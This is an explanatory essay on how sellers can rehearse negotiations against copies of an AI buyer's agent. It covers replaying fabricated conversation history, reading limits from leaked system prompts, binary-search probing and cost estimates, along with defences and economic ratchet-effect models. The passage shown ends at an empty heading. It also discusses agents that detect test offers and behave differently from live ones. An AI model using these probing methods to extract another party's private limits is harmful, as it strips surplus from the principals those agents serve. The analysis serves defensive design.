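# Protecting an AI agent's bargaining position when counterparties can test copies of it

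## What a copy of a negotiating agent reveals

An AI negotiating agent is a program that makes and answers offers on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. Such agents already trade real goods. In December 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, set up a market in its San Francisco office where Claude agents bargained on behalf of 69 employees. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Before the trading, Claude interviewed each employee about what they would sell and what they would pay, and the answers shaped the instructions given to that employee's agent.

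Unlike a human go-between, who keeps a client's bargaining position in their head, an AI agent keeps it in software that anyone who holds it can run again. A counterparty that gets the agent, or something that behaves much like it, can rehearse the negotiation in private and open the real one with whatever offer did best. A queryable copy is one that someone else can question, reset and question again. A prober is a counterparty that questions such a copy, and a probe is a test offer made with no deal at stake. The live interaction is the negotiation that can produce a binding deal.

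### An item worth $100 that costs $40

A reservation price is the highest price a buyer would pay, or the lowest a seller would accept, rather than walk away. Surplus is the difference between what a deal is worth to a party and what that party pays or gives up. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) formalize this for a single item in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. If the buyer's reservation price is b, the seller's is s and they agree on a price p, the buyer gains b − p and the seller gains p − s. Their combined gain is b − s whatever the price, so p determines only how they divide it.

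Suppose an agent is buying an item that is worth $100 to its principal and costs the seller $40, and the seller might probe copies of the agent. The two sides have $60 to divide. A price of $70 splits it evenly, while a price of $95 leaves the principal $5 and gives the seller $55.

The seller knows its own cost, $40, but not the buyer's value, $100. Suppose it makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and thinks the buyer's value is equally likely to lie anywhere from $40 to $120. A price p then sells with probability (120 − p)/80, for an expected profit of (p − 40)(120 − p)/80, which is greatest at p = $80. The buyer pays $80 and keeps $20, not through bargaining but because the seller had to allow for buyers with lower values. Economists call this $20 an information rent, and a prober is trying to capture it.

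The buyer's agent in this example is coherent, meaning its choices fit one consistent set of preferences and beliefs. It never pays more than $100, never prefers a higher price to a lower one, and never trades in a circle that leaves it poorer. So any losses it has don't come from contradictory choices.

### What kind of copy the seller has

The easiest copy to get is a fresh session of a hosted model. A seller who learns or guesses which commercial model the buyer uses can open an account with the same provider and query the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) did something similar with shopping agents in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. They built a mock online shop, showed hosted models the same products hundreds of times with prices, positions and labels shuffled, and estimated what each model responded to. A seller's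 AI then rewrote product descriptions to suit the buyers. A single rewrite significantly increased market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain ranged from 2.5 to 6 percentage points depending on the model.

A fresh session lacks the principal's instructions, including the budget. These are in the system prompt, which whoever deploys the model writes before any conversation, and the seller does not have it. But the seller can guess the budget by giving one session a limit of $80, another $100 and another $120, then comparing how each one opens and concedes with the live agent's first few offers. The comparison only works if the seller tests the same model. In Project Deal, the same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, fetched $65 when Anthropic's larger model sold it and $38 when the smaller one did. A copy can also become outdated when the model is updated.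 Allouah and colleagues found that an update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row of the page to the top.

A full copy of an agent includes its weights and its prompt. If the principal wrote their limit in the prompt, which is the natural place for it, the copy includes that too. In a sample briefing from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a test of agents' loyalty, the owner of a used car asks $15,000, sets a floor of $12,000 and tells the agent not to reveal the floor. That instruction doesn't stop someone who has the briefing from reading the floor there. OWASP, a software-security organisation, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the prompt as a secret.

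A buyer agent can reveal what its consumer would pay even when the prompt omits the number. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, gave an agent only a description of the consumer (a frequent traveller, a graduate student) and had a second model estimate from the shopping dialogue what that consumer would pay. The estimates rose one for one with the values the descriptions were meant to convey, which ran from $50 to $500. When the agent had a confidential dollar budget instead, the estimates rose by only 21 cents for each additional dollar.

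Even a full copy of an agent may lack things that are in neither its weights nor its prompt. If the live agent signs contracts with a secret key held in separate hardware, the copy cannot sign. The prober sets the copy's clock, so the copy has no reliable evidence of whether the live interaction has begun or a deadline has passed. If the live agent consults its principal or a remote server, the prober has to simulate the replies. A copy can also lack ordinary data. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, replayed the logged moves of their own rule-based bargaining agent through its code and reproduced 139,071 of 139,072. The one miss was an acceptance that depended on a table of past results, which had changed between play and replay. This is close to the best case for a copier, since that agent keeps no memory from one move to the next. A prober who receives a copy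 from the agent's owner must also consider whether it is the same program that will negotiate.

A counterparty can build an imitation of an agent from records of past negotiations, without having an account or stealing anything. The quickest method is to show a language model the history and prompt it to answer as the opponent would, as *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) does. Others fit a statistical model. In *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, Rani (2026) trained three kinds of predictor on simulated negotiations, and they estimated the buyer's hidden budget to within 5% of the possible range about 82 to 83% of the time. This result makes the method look better than it is, because Rani generated the data with a formula in which the buyer's offers rise all the way to the budget by the last round. Imitations can also negotiate well. In the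 tournament in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026), a program that had learned by imitation tied for the top group on one side of a balanced freight market.

An imitation lacks anything that the records don't cover, including the value a new principal puts on a new item. Srivastava and Aqlan give a rough idea of the resulting error. They modelled each opponent by an acceptance threshold, the point at which it switches from accepting to refusing, and a single threshold fitted 93.1% of the 19,454 opponents who had both accepted and refused offers. They then used these modelled opponents to predict how a change in their own agent's rules would affect its rating. They correctly predicted a loss, but their estimate of 356 to 379 points was about double the 188 lost in live play.

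### Asking the same question again

A person who hears "would you pay $90?" for the tenth time knows that something is up. A copy starts from the same state every time. The standard interface to Claude is stateless, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains: the caller sends the whole conversation with each request, and may include replies that the model never gave. So a seller can write out six rounds of a negotiation that never took place, put an offer of $85 at the end, note the answer, and then send the same six rounds with $90. Each probe meets an agent for which it is the only offer there has ever been. (Anthropic also has an optional feature, in beta, that stores the conversation between requests, but a stored thread expires five minutes after its last use.)

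When a seller can test copies of a buyer's agent, the buyer loses the protections that people rely on when they haggle. However many times the seller probes for information, a copy cannot become suspicious, hold the probing against the seller, or grow more stubborn.

Game theorists who study players that can run copies of each other mostly assume that a copy cannot tell it is being tested. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, suppose that the AI either never learns that someone has simulated it or cannot act on that knowledge. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) supports this assumption by noting that an agent can be unsure whether it is in a simulation if the simulation resembles its usual surroundings. A program also cannot count its own runs, since the prober can restore the original after each one. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum,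 in *One-Time Programs*, show that a program can be limited to a single run, but only with special hardware. They use a small memory device that holds two keys, gives out one and never releases the other.

### Value, rule and draw

A prober may learn the agent's value, its acceptance rule or the outcome of a random draw, and these are worth different amounts.

The value is what the item is worth to the agent's principal, here $100. The acceptance rule determines whether the agent accepts an offer in a given situation, or how likely it is to accept. In the simplest case, the rule is a threshold. An agent whose principal values the item at $100 might still refuse any price above $70. A seller who knew only the value might ask $95 and lose the sale, but one who knew the rule would ask $70 without needing to know the value. Designers of automated negotiators understood this well before language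 models. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) describes knowing an opponent's acceptance strategy as a huge advantage, and notes that agents often keep theirs secret for that reason.

When a buyer's agent decides partly by chance, it matters whether the seller learns only the odds or also the outcome. Suppose the agent tosses a coin before each deal to set the most it will pay at either $70 or $80. A seller who knows the rule but not the result does best to ask $70, which always sells and earns $30. Asking $80 earns $40 half the time, or $20 on average. A seller who also knows the result can ask for exactly the agent's limit and earn $35 on average, with the extra $5 coming out of the buyer's share. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) call learning the odds mixed-strategy simulation and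 learning the exact action pure-strategy simulation. They give the example of a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, where an opponent gains nothing from knowing the odds but can win by knowing the robot's next move.

Whether a copy reveals an agent's exact random choices or only their odds depends on where the random numbers come from. A full copy computes the same numbers if the program generates them from a stored seed, but it gives only the odds if the live machine draws new ones. In Srivastava and Aqlan's replay, the code reproduced almost all of the fixed moves, but for 77,401 moves that involved chance, the researchers could check only how often the agent had made each choice.

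### How a coherent agent loses its surplus

The most obvious rule for a coherent buyer facing a final offer is to accept any price below $100, since a small gain beats none. Under that rule the buyer's threshold equals its reservation price, so a seller who finds the threshold also learns the reservation price. The seller tests the copy, which accepts $80, $90 and $99.99 but refuses $100.01. Then it offers the live agent $99.99, take it or leave it. The agent accepts, and is right to, because refusing would cost its principal a cent. The seller takes $59.99 of the $60 surplus.

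Better reasoning at the moment of the offer would not have helped the agent. Bergemann and colleagues point out that, in general, two agents can both refuse every losing deal and still get very different surplus. The buyers' loss also doesn't mean that total gains from trade fall. Suppose buyers' values range from $40 to $120. A seller who knew each buyer's value would sell to all of them, whereas half would refuse a flat price of $80. The average combined gain to buyer and seller would rise from $30 to $40 per buyer, but the buyers' share would fall from $10 to nothing.

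In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured the effect of this kind of exposure in a simulated market with a scripted counterparty. A careful rule-based agent kept 0.70 of the surplus it could have reached, but 0.00 after Liu added one sentence in which the agent stated its limit. It kept nothing because the scripted counterparty offers exactly the disclosed limit and holds there, and Liu notes that real language models often fail to exploit a limit they know. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) similarly found that models that knew the other side's preferences described them accurately but did not reliably get better deals. Information does seem to change how models negotiate. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), pairs of identical models made final offers in 17 of 30 negotiations under full information, and in 5 of 30 when each knew only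 its own figure and that some profitable price existed. It would still be unwise to rely on counterparties making poor use of what they learn from a copy, since even a simple program without a language model can follow the rule "offer the highest price the copy accepted".

If the copy had refused everything above $70, the seller would have found that limit and offered $70, and the buyer would have kept $30. But a seller who had never run a copy and asked its usual $80 would also have been refused, and a deal worth $60 would have fallen through. Every defence has to deal with both sellers. The principal can bind the agent to terms announced in advance, such as a ceiling of $70, so that reading the agent's rule tells the seller nothing new. The agent can also draw its threshold at random for each deal, so that a copy reveals the odds of acceptance but not the outcome of the real deal. It can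 decline hypothetical offers and answer only those that bind the seller, so that test offers reveal nothing. Or the principal can keep the $100 figure outside the agent, where a copy cannot reach it.

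## Estimating what probing would cost the agent

All of these defences have a downside for the principal, usually some lost deals, so it makes sense to work out first how much there is to protect. The principal lists who can query which copy of the agent, estimates how many queries they would need and what those would cost, and compares the total with the surplus at stake.

Most counterparties have much less than a full copy. A stranger selling a bicycle may have only an account with the same model provider, which gives them roughly the agent's rule but not its value. The company that hosts the agent has both. A marketplace that hosts agents for buyers and sellers could run any of them against any other. To find the most that probing could cost, suppose the seller has a full copy of the agent from the earlier example, which accepts any price below $100.

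### Seven probes

The seller's cost is still $40, but suppose it now thinks the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Without a copy, its best price is $70, which maximises (p − 40)(100 − p), so the buyer keeps $30.

With a copy, the seller can use binary search, testing the middle of the remaining range each time. It tries $50, and the copy accepts, so the threshold must be at least that high. The copy also accepts $75, $88, $94, $97 and $99, then refuses $100. After seven probes, the seller knows the threshold to the nearest dollar. It asks the live agent for $99, and the buyer keeps $1 instead of $30.

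Each probe halves the range, so finding a threshold within a range R to a precision d takes about log₂(R/d) probes, rounded up. Finding this one to the nearest cent would take 14 probes, the same number as finding a threshold between $0 and $10,000 to the nearest dollar, so expensive items are hardly any safer. Later probes are worth less to the seller. If the seller has narrowed the threshold to a range w dollars wide and asks for the bottom of it, to be sure of a sale, it misses out on w/2 on average. One more probe reduces that to w/4. The seventh probe in the example is worth about 39 cents.

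A language model may give different answers to the same offer, so a careful seller would repeat its probes. If the copy gave the wrong answer one time in ten, the seller could ask about each price five times and go with the majority. That takes 35 probes and gets all seven answers right about 94% of the time. (Mapping a threshold that the agent draws at random for each deal takes many more.)

### What the seller pays and what it gains

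OpenAI charges enterprise customers $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, and five times as much for GPT-6 Astra. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. If each probe contains 3,000 tokens of instructions and invented history and gets a 500-token reply, seven probes cost about 8 cents with Sol and 39 cents with Astra. Real experiments cost about the same. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) ran simulated negotiations that took about 4,000 calls for each of four commercial models. They put the total cost at roughly $1,000, or about 6 cents a call, including the model that judged the transcripts.

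The seller must estimate what the answers are worth before it knows which buyer it has, so that it can decide whether to pay for them. Kovařík and colleagues define the value of information from simulating another player as the simulator's average payoff when it can respond to each possible action, minus the best average payoff it can get without knowing the action. Here the seller is uncertain about the buyer's threshold instead of the other player's action. With a single price of $70, the seller earns $30 from the 30% of buyers who accept, or $9 on average. If it knew every buyer's threshold, it would sell to everyone whose value exceeds $40 and earn $18 on average. Probing is therefore worth $9 per buyer, compared with the 8 cents the seller pays for the probes.

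As in the earlier example, part of the seller's gain comes from new sales, which here make up half of the $9. The other half comes from buyers with values above $70, who lose more the higher their value is. A buyer with a value of $80 loses $10, and the buyer in the example loses $30.

Set-up costs are a bigger obstacle than the price of queries. The seller has to identify the model, get or guess the prompt, and write software to run the tests. If that takes $5,000 of an engineer's time, the seller has to gain $9 from each of about 560 buyers to recover it. An imitation also needs data. Rani's predictors each learned from 2,000 simulated negotiations. Popular agents are therefore at greater risk of being probed. It wouldn't be worth doing this to sell one used bicycle, but it might be for a retailer that meets the same shopping agent thousands of times a day, because what it learns about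 one customer's agent largely applies to the next.

The break-even point also depends on how the agent behaves. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of Alice, who can pay $7,000 to test an AI money manager before trusting it with $100,000. In one equilibrium, the company behind the AI has it steal 7% of the time, which makes the test worth exactly what it costs, and Alice tests five times out of six. If the test were cheaper, the AI would steal less often, and Alice would not test more often. An agent that accepts any price below its principal's value doesn't adjust its behavior to the price of a test, so a seller who can probe it for 8 cents should always do so.

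### If the agent can make counteroffers

In the example so far, the seller makes one final offer. If the buyer's agent can reply with its own price, a seller who knows the item is worth $100 to the buyer can't necessarily get $99 for it. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, two sides who know each other's values take turns making offers, and each round of delay shrinks what they have to divide. If a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now, the side that goes first gets 1/(1 + 0.9) of the surplus, or about 53%. The buyer would keep about $28, almost as much as if the seller hadn't known the item's value to the buyer.

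But that model assumes that the buyer also knows the seller's cost. A prober learns about the buyer without revealing anything about itself, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that theory predicts the informed side can then capture most of the surplus.

*Who Should Know What?* reports how language models bargained when they knew each other's values. Each of ten models bargained against another instance of itself over 15 pairs of seller's cost and buyer's value, with each side opening in turn and a limit of two, four or six messages. The last message could only accept or refuse, so a two-message negotiation was a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. When both sides knew both numbers, GPT-5.1 sellers who moved first took 97.3% of the surplus with two messages, but 74.5% with six. The researchers scored each deal by four times the product of the two sides' shares, so that an even split scores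 1. GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.06 with two messages, the score of a 98.5 to 1.5 split, to 0.83 with six, the score of a 71 to 29 split. Grok 4.7 sellers who moved first, however, still took 98.7% of the surplus with six messages.

An appendix covers the case closer to probing, in which only the seller knew both numbers. When the seller opened a two-message negotiation, all ten models earned more as sellers than they did when each side knew only its own number and that a profitable price existed. When the buyer made the single offer, nine of the ten models gained nothing as sellers from knowing the buyer's limit. This makes sense, because a seller who can only accept or refuse has no use for that information.

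Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that informed models did worse than uninformed ones. Their buyers and sellers haggled over ten cheap groceries for up to six rounds, naming prices at the same time and trading at the midpoint once the buyer's price reached the seller's. When only the seller knew both reservation prices, it got 28% to 42% of the surplus, depending on the model, and informed buyers also got less than half. The informed side tended to drift towards the ambitious prices that the uninformed side named. Cosentino and colleagues found a similar pattern in car negotiations, where the final terms followed the first price proposed much more closely than either side's real priorities. The difference from *Who Should Know What?* probably comes from the rules. A model that makes a single final offer only has to name a price just inside the other side's limit, whereas using the same knowledge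 over six rounds requires holding firm.

Training removes this weakness. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own share as an informed buyer against an untrained seller. Its share rose by 34 or 37 percentage points, depending on the training method. When they trained the seller instead, one method pushed the average price above the buyer's reservation price, which a coherent buyer would have refused to pay. Each training run took at most 192 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $600 at $3 an hour.

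Neither study tested offline probing. The researchers wrote the other side's value into the prompt, so the informed model knew that value but not the rule the other side bargained by. It still had to guess whether a buyer would accept an offer that left the buyer only a few cents. A prober could have tested that and rehearsed every later round. The two-message results are therefore a fair guide to what a prober could take with a final offer, but the six-message results may make counteroffers look safer than they are. If a buyer's agent offers its full budget in the last round, as Rani's simulated buyers do, a seller who had run a copy would refuse every earlier offer. Counteroffers protect an agent only if its rule for making them doesn't lead it to give way in the end.

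### If there are other sellers

Competition can protect the buyer even from a seller with a perfect copy of the buyer. Miceli-Barone and colleagues give the example of a buyer who can get a kilogram of rice on the open market for $2.00. The buyer's reservation price with any one seller is then $2.00, however much the buyer wants rice.

In the running example, suppose a rival offers the same item for $75. A coherent agent then refuses to pay the first seller more than $75, so binary search finds $75 rather than $100. The buyer keeps about $25, only $5 less than the $30 it would have kept from an unprobed seller asking $70. If the rival's item is different, the agent's threshold is its value for the first seller's item minus the surplus it would get from the rival's. A rival item worth $90 to the agent and priced at $65 offers a surplus of $25, so the threshold is again $75. If two sellers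 with the same $40 cost offer identical items and compete only on price, they push the price down towards $40, and neither gains from knowing the buyer's value.

A rival also reduces the principal's loss if the agent refuses an offer. If the agent holds out for a lower price and the first seller walks away, the principal buys from the rival and is $5 worse off than if it had paid $70, instead of losing the whole $30. All this depends on the agent actually checking other sellers and on the copy showing that it does, because a prober will notice if it stops at the first acceptable offer.

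### If the copy lacks the true value

A seller whose copy doesn't contain the buyer's value has to estimate it, and the buyer's surplus depends on how uncertain the estimate is. If the seller knows only that the value is between $80 and $120, its best price is $80, and the buyer in the example keeps $20. If the seller can narrow the range to $90–$110, its best price is $90, and the buyer keeps $10.

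Alavi and Nozari's 720 shopping dialogues show how large the errors in such estimates can be. Each dialogue was about wireless headphones and lasted up to four turns. In half of them the agent had a description of the consumer, who ranged from a graduate student to an audiophile, and in the other half it had a confidential budget. The model that made the estimates did not see the seller's catalogue. The table shows the average estimates, each from 60 dialogues.

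| Intended value | Estimate from a description | Estimate with a confidential budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

With a description, the estimates were off by $48 on average. With a confidential budget, they were off by $92 because they stayed fairly close to what a typical shopper might pay. A seller who charged these estimates would have asked the $500 buyer for $222, which is $278 below the buyer's budget, and would have asked the $100 buyer for $155 and lost the sale. Even with descriptions, the average estimate for the $200 buyer was $260, so a seller who relied on the estimate would usually have lost that sale too.

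When Alavi and Nozari removed every mention of the buyer's job, possessions and way of life from the transcript, it made little difference, and the estimates still rose by 93 cents for each extra dollar of intended value. The signal came from which features the agent asked about and whether it hesitated over a $40 difference. Removing dollar amounts and budget phrases had a larger effect. The estimates still ranked the six types of buyer correctly, but the estimate for the audiophile rose to $1,390.

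These results are weaker evidence about real consumers than they look. The researchers assigned the values to the descriptions themselves, and the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played both the buyer and the estimator. The study therefore shows that one instance of a model can recognise how another plays a graduate student, but real graduate students may pay different amounts. Three descriptions meant to suggest $300 produced average estimates of $290, $386 and $480.

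The study also didn't test offline probing or measure any lost surplus. The estimator used one live conversation per purchase, and no seller used its estimate to set a price. A prober with a copy that included the consumer's description could hold hundreds of conversations and average out the random errors, though averaging wouldn't correct an estimate that is consistently too high. If the copy included the confidential budget, the prober could find it by binary search instead of inferring it. But a prober with only the public model would have neither, and would see a generic shopper.

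That missing context can change an agent's choices a great deal. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as personal assistants for 32 invented users, with access to their profiles or emails. For the same flight request, the agents recommended flights that cost on average $85 more for wealthier users, and $51 less for poorer ones, than when they knew nothing about the user. A seller testing a copy without this data would see prices between the two and misjudge both groups. These figures are prices of recommended flights, not the most anyone would pay, but they roughly indicate how far off a test can be when the copy lacks the principal's data.

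### Comparing the loss with the cost of a defence

The principal can make its own break-even calculation, which differs from the seller's. Suppose there are no rivals, and the principal expects one seller in five to have a full copy and make a final offer. Those sellers leave the buyer $1 instead of $30, which is an average loss of $5.80 across all purchases. Suppose also that a defence would restore the full $30 in those deals but cause some deals with the other sellers to fall through, at a cost of $30 each. The defence pays for itself if fewer than about 24% of the deals with those other sellers fall through. If the probers can only place the value between $80 and $120, they leave the buyer $20, so the average loss falls to $2 and the threshold falls to about 8%.

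## What repeated-sales and purchase-history pricing models teach

Sellers learned about buyers from their purchases long before they could copy them. Economists have modeled how a buyer who knows this should behave, and their main result is the ratchet effect. Accepting good terms today reveals information that the seller uses to set worse terms tomorrow, so the buyer holds back. These models show how much holding back can protect a buyer, and why a seller with a copy of the buyer can get around that protection.

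The early work was about central planning. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a planner who rewards a factory for its output without knowing how productive the factory is. High output this year leads to a more demanding scheme next year, so a productive factory has a reason to produce less than it could and pass for an unproductive one. This happens because the planner can't commit to how it will revise the scheme. To get productive factories to reveal themselves, the planner may have to pay a higher bonus per unit in the first year than it would if there were only one year.

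### Selling to the same buyer twice

The same thing happens between a seller and a buyer. Suppose an item costs nothing to produce and each buyer wants one in each of two periods. Sixty percent of buyers value it at $100 each time, and the other 40% value it at $50. The seller knows these proportions but can't tell the buyers apart. It makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer in each period and can't commit in period one to its period-two price. Both sides value a dollar in period two at d dollars in period one.

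In a single period, the seller would ask $100 and earn $60 per buyer on average, because asking $50 would sell to everyone but earn only $50 per buyer.

With two periods, a high-value buyer has to consider what the seller will learn. Suppose only high-value buyers buy in period one. The seller then knows that anyone who bought will pay $100 and anyone who refused has a value of $50, so it charges each group that amount in period two. A high-value buyer who bought in period one gets no surplus in period two, while one who refused gets $50, which is worth 50d in period one. Buying in period one at a price p gives a surplus of 100 − p, so the most the seller can charge in that period is 100 − 50d.

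At d = 0.9, that is $55. The seller earns 0.6 × $55 = $33 in period one and $80 in period two, which is worth $72 today, for a total of $105. It could instead sell to everyone for $50 in period one, learn nothing, and then ask $100, which would earn $50 + 0.9 × $60 = $104.

A first price between $55 and $100 earns the seller less than either. If every high-value buyer accepted it, any one of them would do better to refuse and pay $50 later. In equilibrium only a third of them accept, so half of all refusers are high-value buyers, and the seller is indifferent between asking refusers for $50 and $100. The seller earns at most $74 this way.

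The table compares these outcomes at d = 0.9 with those in three other cases: the seller can commit, buyers ignore the future, or the seller has a full copy of every buyer's agent. Low-value buyers get no surplus in any of these cases.

| Situation | Price in period one | Price in period two | Seller's revenue per buyer | High-value buyer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller commits to $100 throughout | $100 | $100 | $114 | $0 |
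| Only high-value buyers buy first | $55 | $100 after a purchase, $50 after a refusal | $105 | $45 |
| Everyone buys first | $50 | $100 | $104 | $50 |
| Buyers ignore period two | $100 | $100 after a purchase, $50 after a refusal | $132 | $0 |
| Seller has copies | The buyer's value | The buyer's value | $152 | $0 |

The seller would earn $9 more by committing to ignore what it learns than by using it. Buyers who expect the seller to use their purchases against them demand a discount before they reveal anything, and here the discount costs the seller more than the information is worth. The high-value buyer's $45 is that discount, and a seller that can test copies of the buyer's agent doesn't have to give it.

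The discount grows as d rises. At d = 1, the first price would have to be $50. Low-value buyers would pay that too, so a purchase would no longer distinguish the two groups.

The seller has even more trouble when there are more than two possible values. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, studied a regulator who pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The firm knows its own efficiency, which can lie anywhere in a range. They proved that no first-period payment scheme gets every type of firm to reveal itself. If one did, the regulator would leave each firm no profit in period two. A firm could then copy the costs of a slightly less efficient one to earn a profit in period two. The firm was already choosing its most profitable cost level, so a small move away from it loses very little in period one. Halving the move cuts that loss to about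 a quarter but only halves the gain in period two, so a small enough pretence is always profitable.

A seller who relies on real purchases can't expect to learn each buyer's exact value. Binary search on a full copy of the buyer's agent found it to the nearest dollar in seven probes.

### Longer relationships

The more purchases are still to come, the more a buyer has to lose by revealing a high value. In *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988), Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole studied a buyer who might buy many times and whose value for the good is either high or low. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas explain the argument in their survey, *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition* (2005). If the two possible values are $100 and $50, a $100 buyer who accepts a price above $50 gains less than $50 once, and then nothing. By refusing, the same buyer is taken for a $50 buyer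 and gains $50 in every later period. If each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, those later gains are worth up to $450 today. Whenever each period counts more than half as much as the one before and the relationship is long enough, the seller settles for charging $50.

Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, describe how much this can cost a seller. If the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, a seller who commits to a price of $50 earns $25 per sale on average, or $2,500 over 100 sales. Without commitment, total revenue doesn't grow with the number of sales, because the price stays at the bottom of the range until the last few. A seller who can promise only not to raise the price after a purchase earns roughly $100 times the square root of half the number of sales, or about $700 over 100 sales.

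A long-term contract also helps the seller. In the $50 and $100 example, a high-value buyer with a weight of 0.9 would accept a contract with an average price of $55, because the contract rules out a later increase. Dealing with many people at once may help too. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) shows that a firm with several long-lived workers can regain the ability to commit when its relationships with them depend on one another.

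The ratchet effect can persist even when the buyer's value changes over time and old purchases reveal less about it. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (Banchio and Yang, 2021) showed that, under fairly standard assumptions, a seller who can't commit to future prices still earns no more than it would by posting all its prices in advance. A seller who could commit would want to reward buying by charging less after a purchase than after a refusal. But once the buyer has made a purchase, a seller who can't commit wants to charge more, and the buyer expects this.

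In all of these models, the buyer keeps track of the relationship and cares about later deals. An AI agent that tries to get the most from each deal separately behaves as if d were zero. It would pay $100 in both periods of the example, even if its principal cared a lot about future prices.

### Refusing a purchase and refusing a probe

In the example, a high-value buyer who hides by refusing to buy at $55 gives up $45 of surplus in that period. The seller can persuade buyers to reveal themselves only by lowering the price until hiding costs them more than it gains them.

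Refusing a probe costs nothing if the agent knows that it is a probe. However low the price, the agent loses no item by saying no, so the seller has nothing to offer in return for an honest answer. Hiding from a recognised probe is therefore easier than hiding from a seller who records purchases. (The difficulty is recognising it.)

Even then, hiding works only if not too many buyers do it. Suppose there is one sale, and some high-value buyers' agents recognise probes and refuse any above $50, but will pay up to $100 in the live interaction. The other high-value buyers' agents answer probes as they would real offers. If a probe at $60 is refused, the buyer is either a $50 buyer or a hidden $100 buyer. If fewer than two-thirds of high-value buyers hide, most who refuse are $50 buyers, so the seller asks for $50 and each hidden buyer gains $50. If more than two-thirds hide, the seller earns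 more on average by asking $100 of everyone who refuses. The hidden buyers then gain nothing, and the $50 buyers go without the item.

Patient buyers also interfere when sellers vary live prices to learn about demand. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (2024) considers a seller who switches at random between a normal price and a discount. Buyers who know this may wait for the discount. Suppose the normal price is $70, the price drops to $60 in half of all periods, and buyers value a gain next period at 90% of the same gain now. The paper's formula implies that buyers who value the product at between $70 and $115 would wait when the price is $70, though they would all buy if it were always $70. The seller would therefore badly underestimate demand. A prober can avoid this error by telling the copy that the price is final.

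A buyer who knows how a price-learning algorithm works can plan around it. *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (Vanunts and Drutsa, 2018) studies a seller that announces its algorithm in advance. If buyer and seller are equally patient, no algorithm earns more than a constant price, though a single large upfront payment for all future items earns as much. But if the buyer is less patient than the seller, the seller can earn more by learning. In earlier work the paper summarises, where the buyer discounts the future and the seller doesn't, the seller can use an algorithm whose total shortfall, compared with charging the buyer's true value every time, grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of sales. An agent that ignores future deals is an extreme case of an impatient buyer, so a seller might learn its value from live offers without needing a copy.

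### Prices that depend on purchase history

Behaviour-based pricing means charging people different prices depending on what they bought before. Amazon caused an outcry when it tried this in 2000 by charging new and regular customers different prices for DVDs (Heiny, Li and Tolksdorf, 2020, *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination under Endogenous Privacy*).

Fudenberg and Villas-Boas analyse a two-period version with a single seller and no production cost. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly from $0 to $100. A seller who can't recognise returning customers charges everyone $50 in both periods. A seller who can recognise them charges them more than new customers in period two, so some buyers stay away in period one to get the new-customer price. The lowest-value buyer who buys in period one has a value of (2 + d)/(4 + d) times $100, where d is the discount factor. Returning customers pay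 that amount in period two, and new customers pay half of it. The table gives the results at d = 0.9, with profit and surplus averaged over all buyers.

| | Seller recognises customers | Seller doesn't recognise customers |
|---|---|---|
| Price in period one | $32.55 | $50 |
| Price in period two, returning customer | $59.18 | $50 |
| Price in period two, new customer | $29.59 | $50 |
| Seller's profit per buyer | $42.91 | $47.50 |
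| Buyers' surplus per buyer | $30.64 | $23.75 |

Recognising customers lowers the seller's profit by about 10%. As in the two-value example, the seller would earn more if it could commit to ignoring their history and charge $50 throughout. Hart and Tirole, Villas-Boas, and Acquisti and Varian reached this conclusion in their own versions of the model.

A seller can gain from using buyers' purchase history if the buyers are short-sighted or the seller is much more patient than they are. In models with competing sellers, such as Fudenberg and Tirole's, each firm can try to poach its rival's customers with low introductory prices. One firm might gain from doing this alone, but when all firms do it, their profits can fall. In Curtis Taylor's work on privacy, firms can share customer records. Buyers who foresee this may hold back from buying, which can give a firm a reason to protect their privacy.

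Villas-Boas also looked at a market where new buyers keep arriving and each stays for two periods. The seller can recognise its previous customers, but can't tell a newcomer from someone who waited. The price for new customers then goes up and down. With values spread from $0 to $100 and a weight of 0.4 on the next period, it alternates between about $47 and $38. After a period at $47, some buyers are still waiting, so the seller lowers the price to sell to them. Once they have bought, it raises the price again to identify the high-value buyers among the next arrivals. If the seller could see how long each buyer had been in the market, its profit would fall further, because it would offer those who waited an even lower price and more people would wait.

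### Paying to stay anonymous

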